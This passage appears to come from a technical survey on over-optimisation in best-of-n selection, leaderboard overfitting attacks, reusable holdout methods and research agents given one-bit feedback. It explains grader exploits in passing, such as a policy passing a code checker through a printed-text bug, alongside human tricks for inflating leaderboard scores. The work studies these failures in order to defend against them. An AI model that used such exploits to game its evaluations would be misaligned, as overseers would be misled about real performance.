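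where p is the share of answers that are relevant to the prompt. The gain also cannot exceed σ√(2K) for a divergence of K nats. Selection much beyond ln(pM) nats therefore buys nothing and risks over-optimisation. In terms of best-of-n, the useful n grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded each one's highest gold score for n up to 8,192. With p = 1, the formula's ceiling rises by only 37% as the number of comparisons grows 500-fold. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks and a curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. The data do rule out growth in proportion to M or √M.

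### Where true quality turns

Even with an imperfect reward model, true quality usually rises for moderate n, and with a good reward model it can still be well above the base policy's at very large n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, selected the best of 8,192 answers from the small model Phi-3-Mini. With a 3-billion-parameter reward model, this lifted accuracy by 12.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 41.7% on the harder MATH problems. A 2-billion-parameter reward model gave smaller lifts of 4.1% and 15.4%. With the weakest reward model, the 1.4-billion-parameter OASST, accuracy on GSM8K rose and then declined as n grew.

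Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the decline when OASST selects among answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. Those choices carried at most 9 bits each, whereas the choices among 8,192 answers that improved Phi-3-Mini carried up to 13. Whether selection helps or hurts therefore depends on how well the reward model grades the answers it ranks highest, not on the number of bits.

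Huang and colleagues derive a bound that contains both effects. They compare best-of-n with an ideal policy and measure how well the base policy covers that policy's answers. Coverage here is the average, over the ideal policy's answers, of their probability under the ideal policy divided by their probability under the base. If the ideal policy simply keeps the base policy's correct answers, and one answer in ten is correct, the coverage number C is 10. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base policy's answers. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the ideal by at most

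C/n + ε√n

The first term is the risk that none of the candidates is good. The second term arises because selection can make an answer at most n times as likely. The average squared error on the winners is therefore at most n times ε², so the average error is at most √n times ε. With n = 100, a typical error of 0.02 on ordinary answers could become 0.2 on the winners.

The best n under this bound grows as (C/ε)^(2/3), so cutting the reward model's error to a tenth raises the best n by a factor of only about 4.6. If answers are either right or wrong, a tighter bound applies, and a well-chosen n comes close to the best result any method can guarantee.

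Even with a perfect grader, best-of-n needs enough candidates to include a good answer. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows that best-of-n works if only a small share of a good policy's output consists of answers that the good policy produces at least M times as often as the base policy. With M = 100, about 920 candidates are enough to keep the reward from falling short of the good policy's by more than that share plus one percentage point. Drawing enough candidates to find a rare good answer also makes an equally rare exploit just as likely to appear.

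### Choosing n and softening the choice

The simplest remedy is to stop at the right n. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, estimates the turning point from a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. It needs the true scores only once, for calibration, so they can come from a grader too expensive for everyday use.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the true quality of the chosen answer has at most one turning point as n grows. The theorem is stated too broadly, for every bounded measure of quality. Suppose an answer is good if its score lies between the 60th and 80th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. The chance that the chosen answer is good rises from 20% at n = 1 to 30% at n = 3, falls below 3% at n = 25, and then rises to 63% at n = 1,000. The theorem does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, for instance if only the highest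 scores are misleading.

Another remedy is to keep n the same but choose less greedily. Soft best-of-n picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), so a small λ makes all candidates nearly equally likely and a large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used a proxy that matched true quality except in the top 5% of 60,000 answers, where higher scores meant lower quality. When n is about 50 or more, ordinary best-of-n picks from that top 5% over 90% of the time, and soft best-of-n with the best λ gave about 10% higher average quality.

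Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and subtract a penalty from an answer's score when the prediction is poor. On GSM8K, accuracy then peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. The penalty also carried over to BigBench-Hard, although the network had trained only on answers to GSM8K problems. At n = 512, choosing the answer with the smallest penalty gave 22.1% accuracy there, but combining the penalty with the reward model's score lowered this to 11.0%.

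Huang and colleagues propose a more elaborate random selection rule whose guarantee does not weaken as n grows. In their experiments, it often did not beat best-of-n by a statistically significant margin. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the case against best-of-n rests partly on measuring performance by average reward. They instead use the win rate, how often the returned answer beats one from the base policy, and prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by this measure up to a logarithmic factor. The choice of measure matters for exploits because, under the win rate, a disastrous answer counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly weak one.

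The win rate still falls when n is too large, so Sriraman and Block suggest choosing at random from a fixed top fraction of the candidates. If an exploit with a base rate of 0.1% always scores highest, ordinary best-of-n returns it 63% of the time at n = 1,000 and almost always at n = 10,000. A random choice from the top 1% returns it about 10% of the time, however large n is.

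## A competition leaderboard and a reused holdout set

Scores in a machine learning competition can shape the next answer, whereas in best-of-n selection they only help to choose among existing answers. The organisers publish a set of test items, such as photographs, and keep the correct labels secret. Competitors submit predicted labels, see their scores on a public leaderboard and submit again. The competitor acts as the policy and the leaderboard as the grader, and every submission is scored against the same hidden labels. Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, computes the leaderboard from one part of the labels and keeps the rest for the final ranking.

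### A majority vote of random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how a competitor can climb a leaderboard without looking at any test item. Suppose each label is 0 or 1, and the score is the share of n hidden labels that a submission gets right. The competitor submits k lists of random labels. If a list scores below one half, they swap all its 0s and 1s, which turns a score of 49% into 51%. They then submit a final list made by taking the majority vote of the k lists on each item.

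A random list gets half the labels right on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is 0.79 percentage points for n = 4,000. After the swaps, every list scores at least one half, and the average score is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations above one half, which is 0.63 points. Each list's vote on a given item therefore has a 50.63% chance of being right. With k = 400, an average of about 202.5 votes on an item are right, with a standard deviation of 10. That is a quarter of a standard deviation above a tie, so the majority is right on about 60% of the items.

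For k much smaller than n, the same calculation gives a gain over one half of about

√(k/n)/π

The true accuracy of the vote is still 50%, because the scores say nothing about items outside the n.

The competitor only needs to know whether each list scored above one half, so the 400 replies carry at most 400 bits. Using those bits to learn 400 labels exactly and guessing the other 3,600 would give a score of only 55%. At this stage, doing slightly better than chance on every label gives a higher score than knowing a tenth of them for certain.

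The version with swaps comes from Zheng (2015), *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*. It raised the score on 1,000 hidden labels from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions, close to the 79% that the calculation above predicts. Blum and Hardt instead discard the lists that score below one half, which wastes half the replies. With their version, 400 submissions give about 57%.

The same thing can happen in ordinary data analysis. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) describes an analyst who tests k features on a dataset of random labels and combines those that predict the labels better than chance. Smith puts the resulting score at 55% when k is a tenth of n and 67% when k equals n. The normal approximation used above gives 57% and 71%.

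Rounding the scores does little to stop the attack. Blum and Hardt prove that it works as long as the published scores are accurate to within 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Kaggle rounded to 0.001 percentage points. Their experiment used 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted for the leaderboard, and the attacker did not need to know which ones. The final vote was right on about half of the other 8,000 labels, while its leaderboard score kept rising with the number of submissions.

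The result is very different if a competitor fixes 400 submissions in advance and takes the best score. If the submissions are random guesses, the expected highest score is at most 2.7 points above one half, or √(2 ln 400) standard deviations. To gain 10 points this way, a competitor would need at least 10³⁴ submissions.

### Counting transcripts

The majority vote can gain so much because the replies select it from a very large set. Even with the random lists fixed, 400 yes/no replies allow 2⁴⁰⁰ possible transcripts, about 10¹²⁰, and each transcript determines a final vote that could match the hidden labels by luck.

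This idea also gives a general limit on overfitting. For a single model chosen without reference to the n hidden items, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that its score exceeds its true accuracy by ε or more:

e^(−2nε²)

Now suppose that the model depends on the replies, but that only T transcripts are possible. The final model is then one of at most T models, all of which one could write down before seeing the hidden items. The probability that any of them scores too high by ε or more is at most the sum of their individual probabilities:

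T·e^(−2nε²)

With k yes/no replies, T is 2ᵏ. If the risk of failure is to be at most δ, the final score can exceed the true accuracy by no more than

√((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

For 4,000 items, 400 replies and a 5% risk, this comes to 18.7 points. The corresponding limit on the average inflation is √(k ln 2/(2n)), or about 0.59√(k/n). The majority vote achieves about 0.32√(k/n), so no other way of using k yes/no replies can gain twice as much on average.

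The formula can also be used to find how much feedback is safe to give. To keep the final score within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence, 4,000 hidden items allow about 24 million possible transcripts, which is enough for 24 yes/no replies. Ten times as many items would allow a little over ten times as many replies.

Dwork and colleagues prove a more general version that covers any kind of error, not only inflated averages. If an error has probability β for every fixed transcript, it has probability at most Tβ when the transcript depends on the data, where T is the number of possible transcripts. They use this bound in SparseValidate, which answers yes/no questions about a holdout set but stops after a fixed number of failed checks. If an analyst asks 1,000 questions and may fail at most five times, there are about 8 trillion possible transcripts, equivalent to 43 bits. With 4,000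 holdout items and a 5% risk, the limit on inflation is then 6.4 points, compared with 29.5 for 1,000 unrestricted yes/no replies.

### The Ladder

A leaderboard can also limit its transcripts by announcing only clear improvements. Blum and Hardt's Ladder stores one published score for each competitor and uses a fixed step η. It scores each new submission on the hidden labels. If the new score beats the published one by more than η, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it shows the old score again. With η set to 0.01 and a published score of 0.72, a submission that scores 0.726 changes nothing, and one that scores 0.734 raises the published score to 0.73.

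Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the published score can rise only about 1/η times. To describe a whole transcript, it is enough to list when each rise happened and what the new score was. This takes about (1/η)·log₂(k/η) bits, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. By the transcript count, the inflation is then of order

√(log k/(ηn))

A smaller step reduces the rounding error η but allows more transcripts. The two errors are equal when η³ is about log k/n, so the total error is of order

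(log k/n)^(1/3)

Blum and Hardt prove this bound, apart from a further logarithmic term in n. They also show that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k/n), even if competitors fix all their submissions in advance.

The bound is loose for a competition of ordinary size. With 4,000 labels and a step of 0.1, the proof guarantees only that, after 400 submissions, the published score is within about 22 points of the best submission's true accuracy. But the figure rises to just 27 points after four million submissions.

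The Ladder limits the majority-vote attack much more than its guarantee requires. A competitor learns something only from lists that set a new record. The t-th random list is the best so far with probability 1/t, so 400 lists set six or seven records on average, and fewer once the Ladder requires a clear margin. A majority vote over so few lists improves the score only slightly. When Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to use only the record-setting lists, the Ladder's published score stayed within the range that the best of k random lists would reach by luck.

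Blum and Hardt also replayed a real Kaggle competition on predicting the quality of photographs, with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, and the few swaps among the top ten were not statistically significant. The test showed that the Ladder does not spoil a normal contest, but it could not show an improvement because the ordinary leaderboard had hardly overfitted. They suggest that competitors who use scores only to check for clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

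For practical use, Blum and Hardt proposed a version that sets the step automatically. It publishes a new score if the improvement exceeds s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item difference between the new submission and the best one so far. The step is therefore small when two submissions are nearly identical, and Zheng found a way to exploit this. The attacker starts with a list of half 0s and half 1s and, in each new submission, swaps one 0 with one 1. If both labels were wrong before, the score rises by 2/n while the step is only about 1.4/n, so the Ladder publishes the improvement and the attacker keeps the change. Changing a single label would not work, because the gain of 1/n would only equal the step.

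Zheng prefers a fixed step and simplifies the rule so that the leaderboard shows each competitor's best score at a coarse precision. His rule of thumb is that a precision of 0.1 needs about a thousand hidden labels and a precision of 0.01 needs a million.

### Several accounts and small samples

The Ladder's guarantee assumes that each competitor has only one account. With M accounts, a competitor can collect M separate sequences of improvements, and Zheng's bound on the error becomes

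(M log k/n)^(1/3)

A competitor who opens a new account for each submission sees every score, just as on an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each position on the leaderboard instead of one for each team. A submission then has to clearly beat the score at some position to change the leaderboard, whoever sends it.

An attacker with two accounts can recover hidden labels from a leaderboard that hides all scores, as long as it ranks competitors precisely. In another of Zheng's attacks, account A submits a random list of labels, and account B submits the same list with one label changed. Their ranks show which list is better. The attacker then changes another label in the better list and submits the result from the lower-ranked account. If that account overtakes the other, the new label is correct. If not, the attacker changes it back and tries the next label.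 Recovering 4,000 hidden labels this way takes about 4,000 submissions, at one bit per submission.

Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, found that even a single account can defeat the Ladder when the hidden set is small. They simulated 120 people with 1,000 measured features each, none truly related to the outcome, and used about a third of the people for the leaderboard. The attacker submits 1,000 simple models, each based on one feature. The last model for which the Ladder publishes an improvement uses a feature that happens to fit the hidden outcomes. The attacker keeps that feature, tries adding each of the others in turn, and again notes which one produced the last improvement.

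After ten rounds, the model's mean squared error on the leaderboard was about 0.4, on a scale where predicting the average for everyone gives 1. On new data, its expected error was close to 1. The ten rounds take 9,955 submissions. Each round identifies one of about 1,000 features, which gives the attacker about 10 bits, or roughly 100 bits in total about the outcomes of some 40 people. That is far too many bits for the transcript count to give a useful bound on such a small sample.

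Chaibub Neto and colleagues then added noise to the Ladder. Their variant, LadderBoot, draws b new samples from the hidden items, with repetition, each the same size as the original set, and publishes the average score over these samples instead of the actual score. They tested it on data from one of the DREAM biomedical competitions, in which participants predicted the results of a short cognitive test from brain scans of 628 people. They shuffled the cognitive test results so that any apparent success had to be overfitting. LadderBoot overfitted less than the Ladder in every setting they tried. In their simulations, ten samples per score made the last improvement hard to locate, while 100 or 1,000 samples averaged out too much of the noise.

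An attacker can also average out the noise by submitting the same model many times. Chaibub Neto and colleagues therefore recommend either limiting submissions or rejecting identical and nearly identical ones.

### A holdout set that survives reuse

Many analysts outside competitions develop a model on training data and check it on a holdout set. If the check leads them to change the model and check again, they are in the same position as a competitor on a leaderboard. Dwork and colleagues designed a method called Thresholdout for this case. It relies on the analyst already having a good estimate of most results from the training data and only needing to know when that estimate is wrong.

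The analyst submits a function that assigns each item a value between 0 and 1, such as whether a model classifies it correctly. Thresholdout computes the function's average on the training set and on the holdout set. It then adds random noise to a threshold, such as 0.04, and checks whether the two averages differ by more than the noisy threshold. If they don't, Thresholdout returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree. If they do, it returns the holdout average plus fresh noise and deducts one from a budget B. Once the budget is used up, it answers no more queries.

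An analyst can thus ask a very large number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting. To answer m queries with an error of at most τ, Thresholdout needs a holdout set whose size grows roughly like

√B·log m/τ²

The number of queries can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, and the number of failed checks can grow almost as fast as the square of that size.

The constants in the proof are far too large for direct use, and Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend them to be used this way. For 400 queries, a budget of one failure, an error of at most 10 points and a 5% risk, the stated condition requires about 1.6 million holdout items. In their experiment, Dwork and colleagues set the parameters lower than the proof requires and drew the noise from a normal distribution instead of the proof's Laplace distribution.

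That experiment used 20,000 items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, split evenly into a training set and a holdout set. The simulated analyst kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label was at least one standard deviation in size on both sets and had the same sign on both. It then combined up to 500 of these attributes into a classifier. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the classifier's accuracy was over 63% on both the training and holdout sets, but 50% on fresh data.

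The arithmetic resembles that of the leaderboard attack. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass both checks by chance. Their average correlation on the holdout set is about 1.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.8 for the swapped random lists, because the analyst discards weakly correlated attributes. With 500 such attributes and 10,000 holdout items, the predicted accuracy is 63.3%.

When Dwork and colleagues ran the same analysis through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04, the classifier hardly overfitted to the holdout set. The reported accuracy could still be off by up to 4 percentage points, because Thresholdout returns the training accuracy whenever it differs from the holdout accuracy by less than the threshold. In another experiment, they made 20 of the attributes weakly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout.

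### Why noise permits more queries

Noise increases the number of possible transcripts, because a noisy reply can take more values than an exact one, even though it reduces what the transcripts reveal. Counting transcripts therefore does not explain why noise helps, so Dwork and colleagues use a quantity called max-information. It is the largest factor, expressed in bits, by which seeing the transcript can raise the probability of any particular dataset. If the max-information is b bits, an error is at most 2ᵇ times as likely as it would be if the transcript were independent of the data. The factor 2ᵇ replaces the number of transcripts, T. In practice they use an approximate version, which allows a small probability of exceeding the limit.

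Differential privacy, a concept from research on protecting personal data, gives a bound on the max-information of noisy replies. A method is ε-differentially private if replacing any one item in the dataset changes the probability of every possible output by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.01, no single item can change any probability by more than about 1%. If the n items in the dataset are independent draws, their influences mostly cancel out, and together they reveal only on the order of ε²n bits plus a smaller term, rather than the roughly εn bits one might expect from adding up their influences.

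This leads to a rough estimate of how much noise is best. Replacing one item changes an average over n items by at most 1/n, so noise of size σ makes ε about 1/(σn) for a single reply. According to Smith, ε grows only with √k over k replies, even if the analyst chooses the queries adaptively. The max-information after k replies is therefore about k/(σ²n). Dividing by n and taking the square root, as in the transcript bound, gives an inflation of about √k/(σn). The noise itself also makes each reply wrong by about σ. The two errors are equal when

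σ = k^(1/4)/√n

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Smith gives the same noise level for a simple mechanism that adds normally distributed noise to every reply.

When replies from a holdout set of n items are exact, the error from k adaptive queries is of order √(k/n), so the number of queries possible at a fixed accuracy is proportional to n. Adding noise to the replies makes that number proportional to n². Splitting the data into k parts and using a new part for each query would not achieve this, because each part would have only n/k items, which again limits k to roughly n.

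On the leaderboard with 4,000 labels and 400 submissions, the formula gives noise of about 7 percentage points. A random list's true score is usually within a point of 50%, so the noise almost always determines whether the published score is above or below 50%. The majority vote then gets only about 51% of the hidden labels right instead of 60%. The attacker would need about 32,000 submissions to get back to 60%. But an honest competitor's scores are also typically off by about 7 points, which is more than many real improvements.

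Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, first proved that independent noise allows about n² adaptive queries on a sample of size n. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they needed a sample of order √k/τ^(5/2) to answer k queries with error at most τ. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) simplified and sharpened the analysis, reducing the required sample to order √k/τ².

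*Preserving Statistical Validity*, by Dwork and colleagues, also describes a way to answer more queries without relying on noise. The error is of order √(r log k/n), where r is the number of rounds in which the analyst uses earlier replies to choose new queries, so it grows only slowly with the number of queries in each round. The majority vote attack has just two rounds, one for all the random lists and one for the vote.

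### Why efficient methods stop near n²

In general, a cleverer mechanism could answer far more than n² queries if computing time did not matter. Dwork and colleagues showed that an algorithm can answer a number of adaptive queries that is exponential in n. But its running time grows in proportion to the number of possible items, which is 2¹⁰⁰ for items with 100 yes/no attributes.

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient mechanism can accurately answer much more than n³ adaptive queries from a sample of n items. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to the order of n², which adding simple noise achieves, apart from logarithmic factors. Both proofs assume, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist (functions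 that are easy to compute but hard to invert). They also require the items to have enough attributes that the number of possible items grows faster than any fixed power of n, because with few possible items, a large sample matches the population so closely that exact averages are safe to release.

The proofs construct an analyst who knows the population but not the sample, and who works out which items the mechanism holds. In Hardt and Ullman's version, the analyst uses a fingerprinting code to build about n² queries per round. These codes were developed to fight piracy. A film company puts a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy, so that it can trace an illegal copy to at least one culprit, even if several customers have mixed their copies to hide the marks.

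In the proof, the sample items correspond to the customers and the mechanism's answers to the illegal copy. If the answers are accurate, the analyst can trace them to one item in the sample, leave that item out of later queries, and repeat the process. After nearly n rounds, the mechanism can base its answers on only the few items the analyst has not identified, and the analyst can easily find queries that the mechanism answers badly. The queries also use encryption to prevent the mechanism from computing how they apply to items outside its sample.

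Steinke and Ullman saved a factor of n by using an interactive code. In this version, the film company releases a series one episode at a time and cuts off each pirate as soon as it identifies them. The company can identify all the pirates with about as many marks as it would need to identify one with an ordinary code.

If the items have on the order of n² attributes, Steinke and Ullman's limit holds even for mechanisms with unlimited computing time, and it doesn't require the assumption about one-way functions. For a fixed set X of possible items, *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024) shows that any mechanism needs a sample of at least order √(log |X|)·log k / (α² log(1/α)) to answer k adaptive queries with an error of at most α.

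These worst-case results assume an analyst who knows the population and sets out to defeat the mechanism, so they do not imply that an ordinary analyst will overfit after n² queries. They also do not apply to the Ladder, even though it allows far more submissions, because it only has to report the best score so far, not every submission's score.

### A flaw in every sample

None of these methods protects against a grader flaw, which raises scores on fresh items as much as on reused ones. Suppose a policy exploits the printed-text bug in Ray's code checker and passes 95% of the problems in each of the training, holdout and fresh sets without returning any correct results. Because the training and holdout averages agree, Thresholdout would return a score of 95% and deduct nothing from its budget, however many queries it received. The Ladder would publish the same score as a clear improvement,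 and a private leaderboard that used the same checker would show it too.

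## Research agents told only whether they improved

Researchers who looked for overfitting to heavily reused benchmarks found little, although worst-case theory suggests that such benchmarks should quickly become useless. With exact scores, k adaptive submissions can inflate accuracy on n test items by an amount of order √(k/n), and for popular benchmarks k may well exceed n. Tens of thousands of papers have used the ImageNet photographs, as Arora and Zhang (2021) note in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, and most developed and tested their models on the same 50,000 images.

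In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues attribute the drops to slightly harder images rather than to overfitting. When they kept only the easiest images from their candidate pool, the original accuracies returned almost exactly. Overfitting should also have hurt later models most, because they had more opportunity to adapt to the old test sets. But the ranking of the models barely changed, and each additional point on the old set came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. On ImageNet, a method that predates modern neural networks lost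 11.0 points, and the top-ranked network lost 10.7.

Kaggle competitions avoid this complication because their public and private test items usually come from one random split. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap was within two points of zero. Five competitions had larger gaps, but each had a very small test set, data from only seven people, or a non-random split.

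The largest of these competitions had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public items. On a two-class problem of that size, one attacker making that many submissions could gain about 12 points by taking a majority vote of random guesses. Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of overfitting there, even among the top tenth of submissions. In another large competition, the public scores of the top tenth were about one point too high. Finer statistical tests often found more large gaps between public and private scores than chance would produce, so some mild overfitting probably occurred. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also found that public and private scores generally move in parallel.

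### Why reuse does less harm than the theory allows

Similarity between models may be part of the explanation. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller et al., 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. If a new model succeeds on nearly the same images as an old one, its score is unlikely to be a lucky outlier unless the old score was one too. For models chosen in advance, the standard calculation allows 257,397 models to be tested on 50,000 images before the risk that any score is off by more than a percentage point reaches 5%. Accounting for similarity allows about four times as many.

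The adaptive version of the theorem requires the models to be much more similar. By its formula, 400 submissions on 50,000 images would count as only 20 if every model the analyst might submit agreed with some member of a much smaller fixed set of models on about 99.7% of the images.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes also make it harder to attack. A random list of labels gets only about one image in a thousand right, so its score barely varies and reveals little. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that the number of submissions needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. The paper's best attack on ImageNet started from an ordinary model's predictions and chose only among the most likely classes for each image. With 5,000 submissions, it gained about 3 points,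 whereas the majority vote of random guesses would gain about 10 on a two-class problem with 50,000 items.

Worst-case theory also assumes an analyst who makes the best possible use of every earlier reply. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) studies analysts who make little use of old results or give too much weight to the first ones. Its bounds lie between those for the non-adaptive and fully adaptive cases, and it shows that gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, behaves like such an analyst in various settings. Arora and Zhang object that nobody can really test whether human researchers have such short memories.

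Their own explanation is that successful training methods have short descriptions. They imagine a referee who knew everything about machine learning when the test set was created but has learned nothing since. Suppose k bits are enough to tell this referee how to train an equally good model. There are only 2ᵏ descriptions of that length, and the referee turns each into a model without knowing the test set. The bound from the leaderboard case therefore applies, with descriptions in place of transcripts.

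The description can name momentum without explaining it, because that optimisation technique is older than ImageNet. But it has to explain batch normalisation in full, because that technique came later and researchers may have adopted it because it raised scores on popular test sets. The image classifier ResNet-152 takes between 426 and 1,032 bits to describe, depending on how one measures English text and whether the referee already knows AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. ResNet-152 had an error of 4.49% on the 50,000 images, where an answer counted as correct if the right class was among its five best guesses. With 95% confidence, its true error is at most 7.4% under the shortest description and 9.5% under the longest.

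### One bit per submission

AI research agents, language models that write and run machine learning experiments, can reuse a validation set even more intensively than people do. Earlier agents often got worse results in long runs, and their developers blamed overfitting. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) attribute the decline mainly to noisy evaluation. When their agents reported their own scores on changing data splits, the average position on Kaggle leaderboards stayed near the 57th percentile between 24 and 72 hours. With a fixed evaluation and hidden labels, it rose from the 72nd to the 76th. Choosing the final solution by its score on fresh items instead of the reused ones made hardly any difference. The researchers add that agents with more computing power may still overfit.

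Bertran, Roth and Wu used research agents to test the short-description explanation directly. Each agent, an instance of Anthropic's Claude Opus, repeatedly edited a training script, ran it and submitted the resulting model for evaluation on a validation set. Across eight datasets, the agents predicted incomes from census data, classified synthetic gene-expression data, judged the sentiment of sentences, classified images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and trained a small language model, an image-generating diffusion model and a reward model. A holdout set that the agents never saw measured how well the results generalised.

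In one version of the experiment, the agent saw numerical scores. In the restricted version, it learned only whether a model had beaten the best so far. Unlike Blum and Hardt's Ladder, the restricted version required no minimum margin of improvement and never showed the agent a score.

Because each run was limited to 50 submissions and seven improvements, it is possible to count the transcripts for each improvement separately. With the training data and all random numbers fixed, consider the model that produced the j-th improvement among at most T submissions. The first submission always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. The other j − 1 improvements can fall anywhere among the remaining T − 1 submissions, and replies after the j-th improvement no longer affect this model. The number of possible transcripts is therefore at most

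C(T − 1, j − 1)

which is the number of ways to choose j − 1 places out of T − 1. As in the leaderboard case, Hoeffding's inequality then limits the error. If a run allows K improvements, each gets an equal share of the total risk δ, and the validation accuracy of the j-th one differs from its true accuracy by at most

√(ln(2K·C(T − 1, j − 1)/δ)/(2n))

This holds for all improvements in the run at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The table uses 5,000 validation items, 50 submissions, seven improvements and a total risk of 5%.

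| Improvement | Possible transcripts | Bits | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 5.6 | 3.1 points |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 10.2 | 3.6 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 14.2 | 3.9 points |
| 5th | 211,876 | 17.7 | 4.2 points |
| 6th | 1,906,884 | 20.9 | 4.5 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 23.7 | 4.7 points |

The first row is not zero because even a model chosen without any feedback can score above its true accuracy by chance on 5,000 items. If the agent saw exact accuracies instead, each reply could be any of 5,001 values, and the same calculation would allow an error of about 21 points after 50 submissions. The limits on submissions and improvements have to be set before the run, because choosing them afterwards to suit the transcript would invalidate the bound.

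Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit than necessary when accuracy is near 100%, because scores vary less there. For the final CIFAR-10 model, which is 94% accurate, a tighter inequality reduces the limit from 4.7 to 2.5 points. Across the five classification datasets, the tighter limits ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the observed gaps between validation and holdout accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points.

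On all eight datasets, agents given one bit of feedback matched or slightly exceeded the holdout performance of agents given numerical scores. With three runs per condition, the small advantages may be due to chance. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were often choosing between quite different strategies, with effects large enough to show up in a yes/no reply. The agents were also told to keep a change if the result improved and undo it otherwise, which may have contributed. Agents that saw numerical scores could use them to think of new ideas, but following this rule requires only one bit.

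One bit about improvement is also far more useful than one bit about success. In the earlier search for a secret string of 20 digits, a grader that replied only right or wrong required about half a million queries on average. A grader that reports only whether the number of correct digits beats the previous best requires at most 21, because that one bit depends on a score that gives partial credit.

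### Whether each improvement is real

An "improved" reply can be misleading because a validation score may rise by luck while true accuracy falls. Without a minimum margin, one more correct item counts as an improvement. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose a stricter rule called REUSE. In each round, an agent proposes K changes to the current system and learns only which one, if any, REUSE accepted. REUSE accepts a change only if the new system wins enough of the items on which the old and new systems differ to make luck a very unlikely explanation.

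The required evidence depends on how many histories could have led to the comparison. If REUSE has accepted p changes in the first t − 1 rounds, there are

C(t − 1, p)·Kᵖ

possible histories, because the acceptances could have happened in any p of those rounds and each could have been any of K candidates. REUSE divides a total risk, such as 5%, among all rounds, histories and candidates. The risk of even one false acceptance in the whole run then stays below that total.

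This makes small improvements harder to detect as the search goes on. Suppose there are 10,000 evaluation items and eight candidates per round, and the old and new systems differ on 10% of the items. By Sun and colleagues' formula, a change needs a true gain of about 1.2 points to be detected reliably in the first round, and about 3.1 points in round 50, after six acceptances.

In their experiment, a small language model spent 200 rounds improving a classifier of forest types. Under the worst of the other methods, 20.7% of accepted changes did not improve performance on separate data. REUSE accepted no such changes, and its final performance was within 0.04 points of the best alternatives. Sun and colleagues stress that restricting feedback is not enough if the analysis ignores the information in the decisions. Bertran and colleagues' transcript count includes that information, but it limits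 the error of each accuracy, so it shows that one model is better than another only if their error ranges do not overlap.

### Rebuilding a result from 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues also restricted what came out of the search. After a run with numerical scores, a second agent read the logs and the best training script, and summarised the strategy in a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent received only this prompt, the training data and some starter code. It could not see validation scores or try different settings, and it had at most three attempts to produce a working result.

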